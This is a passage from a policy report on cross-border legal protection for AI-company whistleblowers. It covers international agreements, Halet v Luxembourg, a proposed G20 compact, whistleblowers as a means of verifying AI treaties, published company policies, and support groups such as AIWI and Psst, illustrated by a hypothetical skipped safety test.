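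The express clause would help most, but only if Congress also changed the bill's rules on internal reports. The U.S. Senate bill protects an internal report only if the recipient works for the employee's own employer, but the London researcher reports to managers at the Californian parent. Unless the parent also counts as an employer, the act could cover the researcher and still not protect a report to the people who decide whether to run the test.

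## International agreements and company-wide commitments

International agreements, or a promise the developer makes to all its staff worldwide, could help the Zurich researcher without the United States or the EU extending its own law to Switzerland. But most of the agreements don't require governments to act, and the promises rarely give employees a right that a court would enforce.

### Agreements on whistleblowing in general

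The UN Convention against Corruption, adopted in 2003, is a binding treaty with about 190 parties, including the United States, China, Britain and Switzerland. Article 33 requires each country only to "consider" protecting people who report corruption to the authorities in good faith and on reasonable grounds, so a government that considers protection and rejects it has complied. The article also would not apply to the missing safety test unless the managers had committed an offence such as bribing an official.

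In 2014 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, recommended much broader protection for anyone in the public or private sector who reports a threat or harm to the public interest that they learned of through their work. A warning about an untested model would fit this description well. The Council also recommended that employers should not be able to use a contract to prevent such a report, but the recommendation isn't binding. Switzerland is a member, and its parliament has rejected protection for private-sector staff twice since 2014.

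In 2019 the G20, a group of large economies, agreed principles on protecting whistleblowers, which are also voluntary. Their value is mainly political, because the United States, China and India all accepted them and campaigners there can cite them. India has still not brought its own whistleblower act into force.

None of the three settles which country should protect an employee whose managers are abroad.

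### Halet v Luxembourg

The European Convention on Human Rights has more force, because someone who has lost in the national courts can take a member state to the European Court of Human Rights. In 2012 Raphaël Halet, who worked for the accountancy firm PwC in Luxembourg, gave a French journalist 16 documents about the tax affairs of the firm's multinational clients. The documents did not reveal anything illegal, and a Luxembourg court fined him €1,000. He took Luxembourg to the European court, which held by 12 votes to 5 in *Halet v Luxembourg* (2023) that his conviction had violated his freedom of expression.

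The judges considered six points:

- whether he had another effective way to report the problem;
- whether the information was authentic;
- whether he acted in good faith;
- how strong the public interest in the information was;
- how much harm the disclosure did;
- how severe the punishment was.

On the fourth point, the court accepted that the public may have an interest in learning of conduct that is lawful but reprehensible, or that raises a serious debate about harm to the public, though the interest is strongest when the conduct is illegal. A report about a skipped safety test could therefore qualify even if nobody had broken a law. Californian law gives most AI staff less protection than this.

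Switzerland is bound by the Convention, so its courts must take *Halet* into account. If prosecutors charged the Zurich researcher with breaching secrecy, the judgment would strengthen the defence. But it would not make the outcome much easier to predict, because a judge would still have to weigh six points after the disclosure. Halet waited just over ten years from his disclosure to the final judgment, which awarded him €15,000 in damages plus legal costs.

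The Convention binds states rather than companies, so a researcher dismissed by a private developer would have to argue that Switzerland had failed to protect them. A German nurse won with a similar argument in *Heinisch v Germany* (2011), after the German courts upheld her dismissal for reporting poor care. The San Francisco employee and the Montreal engineer cannot use this route, because neither the United States nor Canada is a party to the Convention.

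### The AI convention and the Manchester Compact

The Council of Europe opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Once in force, it is legally binding on countries that ratify it. None of its articles mentions whistleblowers. It requires remedies for people whose human rights an AI system violates, but an engineer who loses a job for criticising a model would struggle to use them, because the harm came from an employer's decision.

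Britain wants a further agreement during its presidency of the G20 in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the "Manchester Compact" would contain four guardrails:

1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
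4. The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

The statement does not mention whistleblowers or other insiders. This omission matters because the second guardrail depends on developers reporting their own failures. If managers in California concealed the missing test, a government might learn of it only from an employee.

The British government could fill the gap by adding a commitment to the Manchester Compact to protect staff who report AI dangers, whichever country they work in. Its effect would depend on the compact's legal force, which the government has not specified. The G20's AI Prosperity Objectives (2026) are a discouraging precedent because they rely on voluntary support from companies and research bodies. A voluntary compact might persuade some governments to change their laws, but the Zurich researcher could not sue under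 it.

### Using whistleblowers to enforce an AI treaty

Some researchers have proposed much stricter treaties, under which whistleblowers would help reveal whether a country was cheating. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations and restrict research that could lead to AI far more capable than humans. Inspectors can count chips and measure electricity use, but a small team working on a forbidden algorithm leaves much less evidence. The draft therefore relies partly on interviews and whistleblowers. It would void gag clauses, keep informants' identities secret, and offer them and their families asylum and safe-conduct papers.

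*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a government breaking the treaty could intercept an informant's messages to the inspectors as well as punish the informant. The paper suggests that employees visit a building the inspectors control. If every employee has to go and all visits last equally long, the government can't tell who reported something.

Interviewing every employee would be practical at a small developer but not at the largest companies in the AI supply chain, some of which have about 100,000 employees. With 20 interview rooms open eight hours a day and half an hour per interview, inspectors would need about 313 working days to see 100,000 people once, compared with 16 days for a developer with 5,000 staff. Inspectors could interview a random sample instead, but they might then miss the few people who knew about a secret project.

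Asylum would protect whistleblowers from dangers that employment law cannot prevent, such as a Chinese engineer's prosecution for revealing state secrets. Ordinary refugee law may not cover that engineer, because it covers only persecution on particular grounds, such as political opinion. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) proposes giving foreign AI whistleblowers an American S visa, which is currently limited to 250 informants a year in criminal and terrorism cases.

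*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates whistleblower programmes with asylum guarantees as highly feasible within a year. That rating seems plausible for opening an office and issuing visas, but it is optimistic for getting people out of a country whose government doesn't want them to leave. Safe-conduct papers would help only if border guards honoured them, and a government caught breaking the treaty would have good reason to order them not to.

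The decision-making rules in the draft by Scher and colleagues could also discourage informants. An executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, would approve special inspections, and its decisions generally require consensus. If special inspections required consensus too, China could block one prompted by a Chinese engineer's report, and the United States could block one prompted by a report from San Francisco. The other country could still investigate through its intelligence services, but someone who has risked prison to report a violation would want more assurance that anybody will act on the report.

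Such a treaty would do little for the five employees who know about the missing test. The draft limits training and research, so skipping a test on a finished model would not necessarily violate it. Most of the five employees also need their salary, shares or visa more than they need asylum.

### What the companies promise

A developer can protect its staff in every country much faster than governments can negotiate a treaty. OpenAI published a whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements, and replaced it with a longer one in January 2026. Anthropic published a narrower policy in December 2025. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published theirs by late January 2026.

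The table combines published documents with four of the companies' answers to a survey, the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Meta is not in that survey, and the Chinese developer Z.ai declined to answer the questions on whistleblowing. The Alibaba entry comes from the institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025).

| Developer | What it had published by January 2026 | People protected from retaliation | Reports to outside authorities |
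|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A full policy | Current staff and contractors, and former staff where EU law requires it | Protected |
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of its own safety framework | Current and former staff, contractors, suppliers and research partners | Protected |
| Google DeepMind | Google's general code of conduct | The same groups as Anthropic | Protected |
| xAI | No policy | No clear answer | Protected if made to a competent regulator |
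| Meta | No policy | Unknown | Unknown |
| Alibaba | A code of ethics with a no-retaliation clause | Employees | The code directs reports to a compliance officer |

Outsiders can check OpenAI's answers against its policy, but they can't do this for most of the other companies. The survey also had no question about whether the policies cover staff at foreign subsidiaries.

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) applies to the company and its subsidiaries, and to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services. It forbids retaliation, including subtle forms such as isolating someone. Staff may report any good-faith concern that a model could harm people, whether or not anyone has broken a law. If the Californian developer had the same policy, all five employees could report the missing test under the same rules, which no single statute would let them do.

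The policy also lets staff report to outside authorities, including any government body that enforces laws or may lawfully receive reports, without telling the company first. It does not limit these authorities to American ones. The San Francisco employee could therefore write to the EU's AI Office under the policy, even though Californian law might not protect the report. Britain's AI Security Institute may not qualify, because it does not enforce any law.

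The policy has several weaknesses for staff abroad:

- **Former staff.** The general definition of who is covered leaves them out. Only the section on the EU adds them, although OpenAI's best-known threat, the loss of vested shares, was aimed at people who were leaving.
- **Small offices.** The EU section applies only in member states where OpenAI has at least 50 employees. The Whistleblower Directive protects individuals in offices of any size, so someone in a small office could wrongly conclude that they have no such rights.
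- **Missing countries.** An appendix describes local rules for the EU, Ireland, India, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, but not for Britain, Canada, Japan or Switzerland. OpenAI explains that an unlisted country has no additional law or terms that apply to it. That is misleading for London staff, who need to know which authorities are prescribed persons.

None of this protects an employee who goes to the press. When answering a Future of Life Institute question that mentioned journalists as well as regulators, OpenAI said it fully protected outside disclosures. But the note it added referred only to government agencies, and its 2026 policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct.

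The companies also differ on gag clauses. In the survey, OpenAI and Google DeepMind said their agreements could restrict public disclosures but not reports to regulators. Anthropic said its agreements contained no clauses that could deter staff from disclosing safety concerns. According to AIWI, Anthropic had earlier removed non-disparagement terms from its standard agreements and promised not to enforce old ones against people who raise safety concerns.

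### How OpenAI would handle the missing test

OpenAI's policy separates misconduct from "AI Safety Concerns", which could affect what happens to a report. For misconduct, an investigator gathers documents and interviews people. For a safety concern, the compliance team checks whether the right people made the decision with enough information, and OpenAI does not regard this check as a formal investigation.

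Suppose the London researcher worked under this policy and reported the missing test as a safety concern. If senior managers had knowingly skipped the test, the compliance team could conclude that the right people had made the decision and close the matter. If an internal rule required the test, the researcher would do better to report an intentional breach of company policy, because that counts as misconduct.

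Anthropic's policy is narrower but more direct, and covers suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing serious risks. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that reports go to the executive in charge of that framework, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that executive. AIWI praised the company for promising to monitor whether the system works, but could not tell how far the policy covered contractors or what legal basis its protection had.

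### Whether an employee can enforce the promise

A no-retaliation policy does not necessarily give anyone a right to sue. AIWI points out that such policies create enforceable rights only if they do so explicitly and the employment contract doesn't take those rights away. American contracts usually let the employer dismiss someone at any time, for almost any reason. In its policy, OpenAI threatens to discipline people who retaliate, but it does not offer victims compensation or their jobs back.

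A policy could still serve as evidence where local law already protects the employee. In Quebec, for example, a developer would find it harder to show good cause for dismissing an engineer over a report that its own policy encouraged. The Zurich researcher could cite the policy to show that an internal report was not disloyal.

A company could make the promise binding by putting it in its contracts. For example, the Californian parent could agree that an employee's shares will keep vesting while a retaliation claim is pending, and that the employee may enforce this in the courts of the country where they work. The London researcher who lost £600,000 in unvested shares could then sue the company that cancelled them for breach of contract. None of the published policies contains such a term.

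Many developers may not volunteer for this. OpenAI, Anthropic and others have lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that they could expose trade secrets, according to The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy*. Anthropic later supported one such law, California's SB 53. When AIWI campaigned for companies to publish their policies, one sent it a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, declined to name the company in Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*.

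### How much AI staff trust these systems

No published survey shows how many AI employees would use their company's reporting channel. *Call on AI Companies*, a post from AIWI's campaign, reports that many of the current and former insiders AIWI interviewed did not know, understand or trust these channels. That passage does not give the number of interviews, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblower organisation may be unusually worried.

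AIWI has also designed an anonymous survey with Coventry University for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover what concerns staff could raise and what stops them. No results or sample size appear to be public. One unavoidable weakness is that respondents need not name their employer, so the researchers must infer from indirect checks whether they work at an AI company. Those who respond may also differ from colleagues who ignore the invitation.

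Evidence from other industries suggests that staff have reason to be cautious. Beri and Baker studied 30 whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020 and found that 57% to 67% suffered retaliation and four received death threats. The sample came from lists of well-known cases, mostly American, and included only people whose reports succeeded, so the rate among all whistleblowers could be quite different. Half of the 30 first reported internally, but over 80% eventually went outside the organisation.

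AIWI cites a more alarming figure, that people who first reported internally account for 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC. Most whistleblowers report internally first, so they would make up most of the victims even if every route were equally risky. The figure therefore doesn't show how often internal reports lead to retaliation.

### Legal funds, Third Opinion and Psst

Private organisations can help an employee before the law does. Ganz and Koch describe several AIWI services, including a directory of lawyers, many of whom work for free, and grants towards whistleblowers' legal defence. Money matters more when a dispute crosses borders, because the London researcher might need an English lawyer to bring a claim against the subsidiary and a Californian one to deal with the parent over shares or trade secrets.

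AIWI advises people to see a lawyer before they raise a concern, even internally, because the first step can determine which protections remain available. For example, an American employee who tells only a manager does not qualify for protection under Dodd-Frank. Telling a lawyer is also one of the safer disclosures an employee can make. British law protects a worker who reveals wrongdoing while getting legal advice, and the American trade secrets immunity can cover what an employee tells a lawyer.

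AIWI's *Third Opinion* lets employees who are unsure whether they have anything to report anonymously consult independent experts, whom they help choose. The employee sends a question through Tor, software that hides where a message comes from, and is supposed to leave out confidential information. The Dublin analyst could ask whether omitting a certain kind of test would normally be dangerous, without naming the developer or the model. An expert's answer could help show that the analyst had reasonable grounds for a later report. But a very specific question might identify the project, and the analyst could lose legal protection by revealing secrets to an outside expert, because the expert is not a lawyer or an authority.

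Psst, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in the technology industry, tries to reduce the risk of acting alone. Workers can leave information in an encrypted online safe, and Psst's lawyers look for others with similar concerns. This could suit the five employees well, since each might otherwise assume that nobody else had noticed the missing test. If several came forward together, the developer would find it harder to dismiss the report as one person's grievance, though it could still retaliate against all of them.

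None of these organisations can order a developer to rehire someone, restore cancelled shares or extend a visa. A defence grant can pay for the Zurich researcher's lawyer, but Swiss law still limits the compensation the researcher can receive.
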